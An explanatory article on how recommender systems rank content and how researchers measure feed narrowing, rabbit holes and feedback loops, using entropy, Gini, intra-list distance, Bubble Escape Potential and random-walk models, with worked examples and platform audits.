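# Measuring rabbit holes, feedback loops and withheld content in recommender systems

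## How recommender systems choose content, and which harms are in question

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user from a pool too large to show in full. The items may be videos, posts, songs, news stories or products. Unlike a search engine, a recommender mostly works without a query, using records of what the user and other people have done. Examples include TikTok's For You feed, Facebook's Feed and the For You timeline on X. Related techniques produce the suggestions on Netflix, Spotify and Amazon.

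Critics say that recommender systems narrow what a person sees, lead some users step by step to harmful material, and bury legitimate posts without anyone noticing. Researchers have studied the first two complaints for more than a decade and still disagree, partly because they have used the same words for different things.

### From a pool of items to a feed

Most large recommenders share the basic design described in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a paper with co-authors from Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough step called candidate generation narrows what may be billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand. A slower model scores each candidate, largely by predicting how the user will respond to it, and the highest-scoring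 items go into the feed. Many systems then re-rank these items by comparing them with each other, so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the classic method of matching users to items, which represents each user and each item by a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. To score a pair, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for a scale from horror to romance and the other for a scale from comedy to drama. A user at (0.9, −0.2) and a film at (0.8, 0.1) score 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. A film at (−0.7, 0.6) scores −0.75 with the same user and is not recommended. In practice, nobody labels the dimensions, and training finds whatever numbers best reproduce past behaviour. Current systems generate the lists with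 neural networks but still match users to items by closeness in a shared space.

X has published much of its code, so the ranking step is easiest to see there. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the version released in 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and drops any post older than 48 hours. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance of a like, a reply or a repost. The base score is a weighted sum:

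score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The notes to a later code release by X, from May 2026, give a formula of the same form, with negative weights on the chance that the user will block, mute or report (X, 2026).

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. After X's first code release in 2023, S. Messing reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, a pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. A provocative post with a 3% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30, so it ranks well above the pleasant one even though the user is less than a third as likely to like it. Outsiders cannot tell whether X still favours replies so heavily. The 2025 code shows which behaviours the system predicts but not which of them raise a post's score, because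 the release omits the weights X uses in production. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in that code, all with a default of zero.

Other platforms describe similar systems in less detail. Meta says that Facebook's Feed uses thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models. Some of the models estimate whether a user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey, and others estimate whether a post is problematic and should reach fewer people. TikTok replaces some videos when consecutive ones are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound. It also keeps certain videos out of the For You feed while leaving them on the platform, including everything posted by users under 16.

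An item can therefore fail to reach a user at any stage. Moderators may have removed it, candidate generation may not have selected it, a rule may have lowered its score, or other items may have ranked higher. Being outranked is normal. Someone who reads 50 of X's 1,700 candidates never sees the other 1,650, and most of those omissions are nobody's fault.

### Learning from what people do

After the feed appears, the platform logs whether the user watched, liked, skipped or complained, and uses those logs to train the next version of the model. Engineers call such behaviour engagement. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define it as ordinary behaviour on the platform that people think is correlated with value to the user, the company or another party. The definition allows for that belief to be wrong. A person may watch a video to the end out of boredom, or reply to a post because it is infuriating,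 and the platform logs both as interest.

The logs also contain exposure bias, because users can react only to what the system shows them. If a feed never shows someone a chess video, the logs will contain no clicks on chess, just as they would if the person disliked the game. Rank also distorts the data, since items near the top get more attention regardless of merit. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how such distortions compound as each round of recommendations supplies the data for the next. This affects creators too, because a post that does well early gets promoted, which brings it more engagement.

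### Exposure, consumption and belief

Exposure is what the system shows a user, consumption is what the user chooses to watch or read, and belief is what the user comes to think. The three are easy to confuse. A teenager whose feed contains ten dieting videos has had ten exposures. She may skip eight of them, watch one because a friend appears in it, and watch another because she wants to lose weight. Her watch history does not show why she watched either video, and neither her history nor her feed can show whether her view of her body has changed.

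A count of recommended videos measures only exposure. Browsing records measure consumption, which reflects both the system's recommendations and the user's choices. They also include visits unrelated to the recommender. To learn what people believe, researchers usually have to ask them.

### Baselines, counterfactuals and two kinds of error

A baseline is the level against which a measurement counts as high or low. Suppose politics makes up 12% of someone's ranked feed. If a chronological feed from the same accounts would contain 8%, the ranking has raised the share. If politics makes up 15% of all posts on the platform, the same feed contains less politics than the platform as a whole. Both comparisons are valid, but readers can't check a study's claim unless they know which baseline it uses.

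A counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different. If a man watches fitness clips for a month and his feed fills with videos about steroids, blaming the ranking would require knowing what he would have seen that month under another ranking, which nobody can observe. The usual substitute is a controlled study, which assigns some users at random to a different ranking and compares the groups. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the choices of people in the treated group still affect people in the untreated one, as Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*.

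The last two terms, false positive and false negative, describe sorting mistakes. A filter for sexual content makes a false positive when it blocks a video on breast self-examination, and a false negative when it lets a pornographic clip through. Viewers can see the clip and report it, but people who would have wanted the health video have no way of knowing it existed.

### Three metaphors and too many definitions

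People worried about media that reflect their own tastes back to them before web feeds existed. In the 1990s Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab popularised the "Daily Me", a newspaper customised for one reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble", the title of his 2011 book. "Rabbit hole" comes from *Alice in Wonderland*, though some people took it from *The Matrix*. According to *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023), people have used the term since at least the mid-1990s for investigations they pursue independently online. They only later applied it to content that recommender systems lead users to.

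Sunstein feared that like-minded people would associate with one another and society would fragment, whereas Pariser worried about the individual alone with a personalised stream. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen later distinguished echo chambers by their members' learned distrust of outsiders, which means that hearing opposing views does not help. Most empirical work ignores Nguyen's distinction, and much of it treats "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as interchangeable.

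Researchers define "filter bubble" in different ways. Pariser described it as "a unique universe of information for each of us", which, read literally, covers any personalised feed. Nguyen defines it as a network that leaves out relevant voices. Axel Bruns requires a group of people who choose to communicate with each other and exclude outsiders, which could happen in a group chat with no algorithm. Leysen and co-authors define it as a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. A feed that has been equally one-sided since its first day is therefore a bubble under Nguyen's definition but not under Leysen's. The survey by Pappalardo and colleagues adds a definition in which the items match the user's own preferences or beliefs, which comes close to describing any recommender that works.

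The numerical measures differ at least as much. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani list three:

- Chitra and Musco (2019) calculated how far people's opinions differ from those of their network neighbours, in a simulation run on real follower networks.
- Kitchens and co-authors (2020) took the share of a person's news-site visits, over four weeks, that went to sites of the opposite political slant.
- Haroon and co-authors (2022) averaged the political slant of the videos that YouTube recommended.

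Someone who reads a newspaper with opposing views every morning but gets one-sided suggestions on YouTube would correctly be classed as open-minded on the second measure and enclosed on the third.

This partly explains why studies of echo chambers disagree. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, sorted 129 studies, using "echo chamber" to include filter bubbles. They found that 76 supported the idea, 27 had mixed results and 26 offered little or no support. The results vary strongly with method. Studies of who connects with whom tend to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of people's whole media diet tend not to. The 76 supportive studies are therefore weak evidence about recommenders, since like-minded accounts can cluster because people chose their friends. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social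 Networks*, also find no single accepted definition of an echo chamber and ask researchers to state how they measure one.

### A loop with three variables

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani propose measuring three variables instead of asking whether bubbles exist: what users engage with, what the recommender shows them, and what users think. Three causal links connect these in a loop. Engagement affects what the system shows, because the system learns from it. What the system shows may affect what people think. What people think affects what they engage with next, a tendency psychologists call selective exposure. If each link is strong enough, a slight preference could grow with each pass through the loop.

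They prefer this model partly because it turns a metaphor into separate questions that evidence can answer. It also exposes the assumption that a narrow feed changes people. That is the popular fear, but many studies show only that the feed is narrow, and its effect on people needs its own test. The model can also be used to ask where the process stops. A loop need not run forever, because a re-ranking step may force some variety, people have limited time each day, and friends and family influence them too.

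The three authors say that the algorithm sets only one of the three arrows in the loop, the one from engagement to what appears in the feed. Human psychology and the rest of society govern the other two, so a platform cannot simply redesign them. Creators add a further complication by making more of whatever the system currently rewards. The authors think every arrow probably exists in some form, with effects that may be small and that vary with context. In 2023 they knew of no study that had measured the full loop with real users of a recommender.

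They did sketch one, for the suspicion that a video platform pushes people toward violent extremism. Researchers would build a classifier to rate how extreme each video is. Engagement would be the probability that a user watches at least two minutes of a video on offer, given its extremity and its position. Exposure would be the average extremity of the recommendations, and a survey on sympathy for violent radicalisation would capture belief. Three experiments would follow, over perhaps six months:

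1. A browser extension engages with extreme videos in the background, and researchers watch how the recommendations change.
2. Researchers alter the extremity of some users' feeds, perhaps only downward for ethical reasons, and survey those users before and after.
3. Researchers track what the same users go on to watch.

The last step is the weakest, because an altered feed could change people's viewing habits without changing their convictions, and it would be hard to distinguish these two effects with this design.

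The belief requirement also fits political persuasion well, but it fits less well when the exposure itself is the harm, as when a feed shows a child a graphic video. It does not cover harm to the author of a post that the system never showed to anyone.

The old metaphors conflate at least five things that need to be measured separately. Narrowing is a fall over time in the variety of what the system shows one user. Escalation is a rise in severity over successive recommendations. A feed can narrow to woodworking without escalating. Amplification is greater exposure to a kind of content than a stated baseline would have given. A feedback loop is a cycle in which exposure changes behaviour, behaviour becomes training data, and the data change later exposure, whether or not anyone's beliefs change. Wrongful omission is the failure to show an item that the system should have shown by some stated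 standard.

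## Narrowing: how variety in a feed is measured

Narrowing is a change over time, so detecting it requires measuring the same person's feed at least twice. If cooking made up 70% of a woman's feed in her first week and still makes up 70% a year later, her feed is narrow but hasn't become narrower. It may have started that way because she told the app at sign-up that she liked cooking.

Differences between users do not show that any one feed has narrowed. One person may see only football and another only cooking, although neither feed has changed since the first day. Users can also become more alike while each one's choices become more varied, as happens in some simulations.

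Some studies mix these comparisons. Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, analysed a year of records from 400,000 users of a Chinese short-video app. They counted a user as "in" a bubble in any week when that user saw fewer categories than the median user. No more than half of users can fall below the median. If every feed lost half its categories, the share of users in a bubble would not change, so their finding that this share stayed largely constant is weak evidence about narrowing. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) applies a similar test over seven days and reports a rising share in a bubble among inactive users, who watch fewer than three videos a day. Somebody who watches two videos cannot see more than two top-level categories, so the test may partly measure light use.

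The measured change in variety can also depend on which dates a study compares. Li, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform*, followed 569,975 people who joined the Chinese app Kuaishou on 1 January 2021. ("Information cocoon" is their term for being stuck in homogeneous content, whatever the cause.) The variety of what the app showed these users rose for about two months and then mostly fell, so comparing only the first week with the last could miss much of the fall.

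Measured variety also depends on the length of the period measured. According to *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), TikTok users spend most of a short period on a few clusters of videos, but the clusters change, and users' long-term viewing covers far more topics. If someone watched only one topic each day, and a different one every day of the week, a daily measure would show no variety, while a weekly measure would show seven topics in equal shares.

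### The formulas, and one worked example

Suppose a recommender shows a user 40 videos in January, ten each on cooking, football, travel and music. In June it shows her another 40, with 28 on cooking and four on each of the other topics.

The simplest measure is category coverage:

coverage = categories shown ÷ categories available

With only these four categories available, coverage is 100% in both months. A topic with one video counts as much as a topic with 28, so coverage falls only when a topic disappears. Coverage also tends to rise with the number of videos, so researchers should compare samples of the same size.

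Shannon entropy takes the proportions into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feed that belongs to category i, and the result is in bits. In January each topic has a share of 0.25 and contributes 0.5 bits, for a total of 2, the maximum for four categories. In June cooking contributes 0.36 bits and the other three topics about 0.33 each, so the total is about 1.36, equivalent to about 2.6 equally common topics. Studies that use natural logarithms would report 1.39 and 0.94 for these two feeds, so entropy figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base.

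Heavy users tend to see more categories, which raises their entropy. To correct for this, Li and colleagues divide each user's entropy by the highest value possible for the number of categories, k, that the user encountered:

normalised H = H ÷ log₂ k

In the example, normalised entropy falls from 1 to 0.68. However, the correction can hide a loss of topics. If the June feed had held 20 cooking videos and 20 football videos, k would have dropped from four to two, but the normalised entropy would still be 1. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of available categories would show that loss, but it would no longer correct for how much each person watches.

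Average pairwise distance, also known as intra-list distance, can work without categories:

ILD = sum of d(i, j) over all pairs of items ÷ number of pairs

d(i, j) measures how different items i and j are, for instance by the distance between the lists of numbers a recommender uses to represent them. In the crudest version, d is 0 for two videos on the same topic and 1 for two on different topics, and the average falls from 0.77 to 0.49.

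Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) proved in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion* that this popular measure can reward near-duplicates. For example, political videos could be placed on a scale from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). Two copies of a video at 0 and two copies of one at 1 have an average distance between pairs of 0.67, while four different videos spaced evenly along the scale average only 0.56. A system that maximised the measure would choose the duplicates and leave out the middle. Ohsaka and Togashi found the same tendency in real data on films and Amazon products, and concluded that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating diversity. The minimum distance between any two items catches duplicates, but a single similar pair is enough to make it low.

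*Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, notes that average distance also ignores the order of the items, which may affect how varied a list seems to the reader.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly a total is divided:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

For one user's feed, xᵢ is the number of videos in category i, n is the number of categories and x̄ is the average number of videos per category. The coefficient is 0 when every category has the same number of videos and approaches 1 when one category out of many has all of them.

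| Measure | January (10/10/10/10) | June (28/4/4/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Category coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Shannon entropy | 2 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.68 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.45 |

Researchers often use the Gini coefficient to measure something other than the variety in one person's feed, so readers need to check what a published figure counts. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how unevenly a system spreads exposure among all the products in a catalogue. *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses it to measure how unequal Twitter users are in the variety of what they retweet. If a platform showed a quarter of its users only cooking, another quarter only football, and each remaining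 quarter one other topic, exposure would be equal across the four topics and the Gini coefficient would be 0, even though every user had a one-topic feed.

These formulas don't depend on what the topics are. If June's 28 cooking videos had been about self-harm instead, every entropy, coverage and Gini figure in the table would be the same. Entropy would also stay at 1.36 bits if the feed switched from 28 cooking videos in June to 28 self-harm videos in July. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes pairing entropy with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution differs from another. The divergence would register this switch, but it would also register a switch from self-harm back to cooking.

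### Bubble Escape Potential

A fall in entropy also doesn't show whether the recommender or the user caused it. The recommender may have stopped offering travel videos, or the user may have stopped watching them. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (December 2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues tried to separate these causes by asking what happens when a user tries to escape the bubble. They consider a bubble more severe if the user tries to escape and still sees little that is new.

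They could not ask the same people to live through two versions of the same weeks, so they used simulated ones. The procedure, which they ran on a set of film ratings and a set of Amazon book reviews, goes as follows:

1. The researchers take 1,000 frequent users from the real data to train the recommender, and pick 200 of them at random. A language model infers each one's tastes and habits from their history and then plays that person.
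2. The 200 simulated users first act as explorers. Their instructions tell them to broaden their horizons and choose a few items that do not match their tastes. The researchers set their activity and appetite for variety to the maximum.
3. In each of eight rounds, the recommender shows every user a list, the users choose from it, and the recommender retrains on their choices.
4. The same 200 users start again with the opposite attitude. They trust the recommender and stick to their tastes, with activity and appetite for variety at the minimum, for another eight rounds.
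5. For each round, the researchers count the distinct categories that each user was shown. They divide the explorers' total by the passive users' total, then average the eight ratios.

In symbols, where D is the number of categories shown to user u in round t as an explorer and D′ is the number shown to the same user when passive:

BEP = (1/T) Σₜ (Σᵤ Dᵤₜ ÷ Σᵤ D′ᵤₜ)

If explorers see 12 categories on average and passive users see 10, the score is 1.2. A score of 1 would mean that explorers saw no more categories than passive users, and a lower score means a more severe bubble.

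On the film data, recommenders that predicted choices more accurately tended to score lower. TiCoSeRec, which relies on the order of a user's recent choices, included the film the user watched next in its top 20 suggestions 25.7% of the time and scored 1.24. A recommender that chose films at random did so 0.1% of the time and scored 1.35. Very active users also tended to have low scores, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that effort alone is not enough to escape.

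They replaced between 10% and 90% of the recommendations with random items, expecting that this might loosen the bubble. In their most surprising result, the score fell instead, reaching its lowest point at about 30% and returning to its original level only at around 70%. By this measure, mild randomisation did not loosen the bubble for the simulated users.

It is doubtful that their feeds became less varied, however, because the score is a ratio. Suppose explorers see 12 categories and passive users see 10, and random items add two new categories to each feed. The score drops from 1.20 to 14 ÷ 12, or 1.17, although everyone now sees more categories. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023), an earlier simulation that tracked entropy, found that adding randomness relieved narrowing but could make users less satisfied. The two results are compatible, since a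 passive user can gain variety from random items without an explorer gaining more than the passive user does.

The score of 1.35 for random recommendations is harder to explain. A random recommender doesn't use data on what users do, so it should respond no better to an explorer than to a passive user, and the score should be close to 1. The score is probably higher because the explorers' activity is set to the maximum, so they go through more pages and see more categories. If so, every Bubble Escape Potential score partly measures how far people scroll. The measure also shares coverage's weakness of counting a list with 19 thrillers and one musical the same as a list with ten of each.

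The simulated users may not behave like real people. Their choices matched real users' preferences about 68% of the time. They gave the lowest rating to 0.1% of films, against 5.6% for the real users, so they may rate films too generously to show how people react to recommendations they dislike.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, applied the idea to live platforms a month later. They trained two simulated users on the recorded viewing of two real people. On fresh accounts on the video platform Bilibili, the number of categories in a window of 50 videos fell by 20% for one and 40% for the other after 800 interactions. Each simulated user then watched normally for 400 steps on an account and reversed its behaviour for the next 400, lingering on videos it would have skipped and skipping those it would have watched.

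They kept the name Bubble Escape Potential but redefined it as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mixes of categories before and after the reversal. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no categories in common. Bilibili scored 0.34 and 0.27 for the two users, Kuaishou 0.27 and 0.24, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, 0.29 and 0.11. For one user on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the feed to 6.25%, and music took much of its place.

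This version measures how readily a feed responds to changed behaviour, which is useful, but not whether the feed gets broader. A feed that went from only comedy to only music would score a perfect 1, although the original formula would show no gain in variety. Zhao and colleagues also had no matching account that carried on as before, so some of the change may be ordinary drift over 400 videos. The ranking of the three platforms is suggestive at best because it rests on two simulated users.

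### Categories, bad variety and willing specialists

The choice of categories can also reverse the result, even when the calculations are correct. In the 40-video example, suppose the ten January cooking videos were all about Italian food, and the football, travel and music videos also had one subtopic per topic. In June the 28 cooking videos cover seven cuisines, with four videos each, while the other topics still have one subtopic each. Entropy by topic falls from 2 bits to 1.36, but entropy by subtopic rises from 2 bits to 3.32, because the feed now has ten equally common subtopics instead of four.

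Whether variety appears to fall can depend on how fine the categories are. In the data of Sukiennik and colleagues, coverage of the 58 top-level categories fell over the year, but coverage of the 326 second-level categories did not. They suggest that a new user might watch games, films and music at first, and by December watch mostly games, but of four or five different kinds. The records left out videos that users skipped at once, so they reflect what people watched more than what the app showed them. Yang and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in a simulation in which language models played Amazon shoppers over 15 rounds. For one recommender, the entropy of the toys on offer ended below its starting level when measured with 41 categories, but stayed at about one and a half times its starting level throughout when measured with 191. A study that reports only one level of categories can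 therefore be accurate but misleading.

A varied feed can also be harmful. A feed with ten videos each on self-harm, starvation diets, miracle cures and dangerous stunts has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as the January feed. If it had started with 28 self-harm videos and four on each of the other topics, re-ranking to even out the topics would have raised its entropy from 1.36 bits to 2, but all 40 videos would still be harmful.

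Some people, by contrast, want a narrow feed. A chess player preparing for a tournament may be delighted when chess fills her recommendations, and it would be odd to call this a failure of the system. Some people also specialise without help from a recommender. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) presents a model to explain why an earlier study found this among film viewers. In the model, people do not know how much they will enjoy a film until they have seen it, but they learn something about similar films from each one they watch. Someone who enjoys *John Wick* learns a good deal about whether she will enjoy *John Wick: Chapter Two* and much less about whether she will enjoy a costume drama.

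In one model's example with four items, a user initially expects a value of 0 from each, then tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. Her estimate rises to 0.25 for the two nearest items, but only to 0.125 for the most distant one. She also becomes more certain about the near items, which makes them still more appealing if she dislikes risk. So she picks one of them next, and over many such choices her viewing narrows. Recommendations counteract the narrowing in this model because she learns from them about good items farther away. More varied consumption did not always leave the simulated users better off.

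This is a serious objection to treating every fall in entropy as harm. Real users may well learn what they like in much the same way, and a recommender that forced costume dramas on them would raise entropy but leave them less satisfied. But a model cannot show how much of the narrowing on a real platform is voluntary.

### Can considered preferences be measured?

One reply is that narrowness matters only when it departs from a person's considered preferences, meaning what she would want on reflection rather than what she happens to watch. This fits the chess player's case well. It also explains why the June feed is harmless if it is about cooking and she likes cooking, but alarming if it is about self-harm and she wishes it would stop. This standard is difficult to apply because someone has to find out what her considered preferences are.

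Behaviour on the platform is a poor guide to how much variety people want, because that behaviour is what is in dispute. Li and colleagues tried a more deliberate signal, the creators people choose to follow. Users who followed more varied creators also watched somewhat more varied videos, with a correlation of 0.167 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But people can follow only creators they have come across, and on Kuaishou they find many of them through the recommender. When the researchers counted only follows that users made outside the recommender, for instance after a search or a friend's tip, the correlation was 0.004, which is practically zero. They conclude that the recommender fails to capture some of the variety users want, but following someone could equally be too rough a measure of what a person wants.

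Narrowing can also be measured by satisfaction. *CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats a bubble as overexposure that makes people enjoy a topic less. Someone who loves dance music may be bored after dozens of dance songs in a row, and the paper's simulated users quit when this happens. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't flag people who are happy with a narrow feed. But it would miss the users people worry about most, such as a teenager who keeps watching videos about self-harm without getting bored.

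The remaining option is for a platform or researcher to ask people what mix of topics they want and compare the answer with what they get. If a user wants about half her feed to be cooking and receives 70%, the excess is 20 percentage points. For someone who wants no self-harm videos, any such video would count as excess. Facebook's "worth your time" question suggests that surveys of this kind are feasible. They would be more informative than entropy alone, though people may give answers that sound respectable rather than accurate ones, or answers they would no longer agree with a week later.

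After six months of cooking videos, a user may sincerely want more of them, but a survey taken only then cannot show whether the feed served that preference or produced it. Surveying the same people before the six months as well would help. People also cannot ask for subjects they have never thought of. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) objects that most attempts to diversify feeds happen out of sight and give users no say, and proposes that the system interact with users to find topics they had not considered. Their reactions would be some evidence of what they had been missing, but only for the topics the system suggested.

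## Rabbit holes: escalation, saturation and getting stuck

The term "rabbit hole", which the European Commission uses in its investigations of platforms, usually combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. One theme fills the feed (saturation), the items on that theme become more severe (escalation), and the user cannot easily get out (entrapment).

A feed in which 80% of the videos are about baking is saturated, but the videos don't become more extreme, and the user can leave by watching something else. Escalation can happen even when a topic takes up little of the feed. Suppose dieting videos stay at 5% of a varied feed but go from salad recipes to week-long fasts over two months. A man who has given up gambling may be stuck with betting tips that make up a tenth of his feed however often he skips them, even though they don't take over the feed or become more extreme.

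Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, found something close to pure saturation. In September 2025 they ran simulated accounts that first watched and liked 25 videos on one side of a polarising topic. For the next 15 days the accounts liked every video TikTok showed them that was on that side or about cooking. On the eight accounts interested in US politics, videos matching the accounts' interests soon filled about 60–80% of the feed. Cooking videos made up about 25%, a smaller share than political videos throughout. The balance between left-leaning and right-leaning videos did not drift.

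This does not rule out escalation, because a feed could become more severe without changing sides, for example by going from campaign speeches to calls for political violence. The experiment also never tested what happened when an account stopped showing interest in politics, so it could not show whether the accounts were stuck.

Videos on other topics became rarer even though the accounts kept liking them. The eight accounts interested in climate change saw only six climate videos between them, and cooking videos took over their feeds. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) describes a similar drift without escalation on another platform, where recommendations moved from political topics to entertainment almost at once.

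### Leaving the mainstream

*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) was an early attempt to formally define rabbit holes in a way that researchers could apply automatically, without labelling videos by hand. Its definition requires both a user who follows personalised recommendations and an "attractor", a category of videos that quickly pulls the recommendations away from what a new user would see.

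Their model has a catalogue of 1,000 videos, of which 100 belong to a special category, B. The recommender stores the last ten videos each user watched and picks the next one from B with a probability equal to B's share of those ten. A user with three B videos in her history has a 30% chance of getting another. She watches every video she is recommended, though real users often don't, and each new video replaces the oldest one in her history.

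Every user in this model eventually sees either only B videos or no B videos. A user whose ten-video history is all B or has no B stays in that state permanently, and every other user eventually reaches one of the two. In a simulation of 100 users with random starting histories, 31 started with no B videos and so could never get one.

B's expected share across all users stays at 10% throughout, because each new video in effect copies the type of one of the previous ten. A platform that tracked only this average would miss its users splitting into two groups with no videos in common.

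In this model, comparing users' recommendations could also reveal a rabbit hole, even if we don't know what the videos are about. Users inside B all get recommendations from the same 100 videos, so if each gets 50, any two users will share about half. Two users outside B get theirs from 900 videos and share about one in 18. Unusually similar recommendations are therefore a sign that people have ended up in the same narrow category.

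Le Merrer and colleagues ran bots on YouTube in February and March 2022. The bots watched about five minutes of each video and collected roughly 300 recommendations from the home page before and after it, for a total of 16.4 million. When bots watched only children's videos, such videos rose from about 6% of their recommendations to nearly 59%, and most of the increase came in the first three videos.

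In the main experiment, bots started from children's channels or from one of four categories that Ribeiro and co-authors had identified by hand in 2020: mainstream media, the "intellectual dark web", the "alt-light" and the "alt-right". Autoplay chose the rest of each five-video session. A clustering algorithm then grouped the 5,438 sessions by the similarity of their recommendations, without using the categories. The groups had a Rand index of 77% against the original categories, meaning that for 77% of pairs of sessions, the two classifications agreed on whether the pair belonged together. With the three right-wing categories merged into one, the best score was 88%.

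Those figures overstate the method's accuracy, because many pairs match by chance. The same groupings score 0.27 and 0.75 on a version of the index that corrects for this, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The method separates children's, media and right-wing channels well, but it is poor at distinguishing the alt-right from milder neighbouring groups. Le Merrer and colleagues take this poor separation as evidence of one large right-wing rabbit hole, but it also means that their method would probably miss escalation within that rabbit hole.

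They also measured each category's attraction strength, which is the share of its sessions that have left the mainstream after a given number of videos. To represent the mainstream, they averaged the recommendations that fresh profiles received before watching anything. They then compared later recommendations with this average on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical proportions). A session counts as having left the mainstream when it scores below 0.188, a threshold they chose because 95% of fresh profiles scored above it.

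By this measure, children's videos were much stronger attractors than extremist ones. Almost every session that began with a children's video or with the technology magazine *Wired* had left the mainstream after one video. Only about 45% of the sessions that began on The Golden One, an alt-right channel, had left after two videos, a smaller share than for sessions that began with a random video from the home page. Le Merrer and colleagues suspect that YouTube avoids autoplaying extreme content and so leads viewers back to ordinary videos.

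This measure doesn't require anyone to decide which content is bad, but it can't distinguish nursery rhymes from propaganda. Because the bots never tried to leave the rabbit hole, the YouTube data show only that recommendations moved away from the mainstream, not that people get trapped, as users do in the model.

In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) later simulated users who follow recommendations less closely. Some resist the recommender and choose from the whole catalogue. Others look at the recommendations but pick according to their own taste, and a small random factor represents advertisements, friends' tips and mistakes. The simulation restarts each user many times from the same history, which gives a range of possible paths instead of one. It also includes a version without a recommender, which is a better baseline than a fresh profile because it shows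 what the same simulated user would have chosen alone. However, the data are synthetic, and users count as "radicalized" if enough of what they consume is harmful, which is closer to saturation than to a change of belief.

### Random walks and the way out

Researchers can also draw a map of recommendations, with a point for each video and arrows to the videos the platform suggests next. A random walk on the map simulates a user who keeps picking suggested videos at random.

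Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020), in *Tubes & Bubbles*, used such maps to study topological confinement, their term for how much the layout of the recommendations restricts where a user can go. Starting from 684 YouTube videos, they followed the non-personalised suggestions three clicks deep and reached an average of about 3,200 videos per map. They measured the size of each map and the entropy of the videos visited on 100,000 random walks.

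Larger maps tended to produce less varied walks, with a correlation of −0.71 between map size and entropy. Popular videos tended to have small, densely linked maps, in which a walker came across many different videos from a limited pool. Six people who rated the suggestions for similarity, without knowing the entropy scores, found them most alike where entropy was highest. Part of the correlation may come from the three-click limit. Roth and colleagues did not collect suggestions for videos at the edge of a map, so walks that reached those videos often could not continue, and large maps have more of them.

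They found that recommendations tended to keep users within a topic, especially in music, but found little sign of escalation. The recommendations tended to lead to videos with a higher ratio of likes to dislikes, so they did not seem to trap users among controversial videos. That ratio is a weak measure of severity, though, because an extremist video watched only by admirers would also have a high ratio.

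A map can also show how long it takes to get out. Suppose every video is mainstream, borderline or severe, and the chance of what comes next depends only on the current video:

| Current video | Next is mainstream | Next is borderline | Next is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Severe | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the long run, moves from one level to the next must balance moves back. If m, b and s are the shares of views that are mainstream, borderline and severe, then 0.1m = 0.2b and 0.1b = 0.3s. The shares add up to 1, so 60% of views are mainstream, 30% borderline and 10% severe.

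The time it takes to leave requires a different calculation. Let B and S be the average number of steps needed to reach a mainstream video from a borderline and a severe one:

B = 1 + 0.7B + 0.1S

S = 1 + 0.3B + 0.7S

The solution is B = 6.7 and S = 10, so a user who reaches a severe video needs ten steps on average to get back to the mainstream, even though severe videos make up only a tenth of all views.

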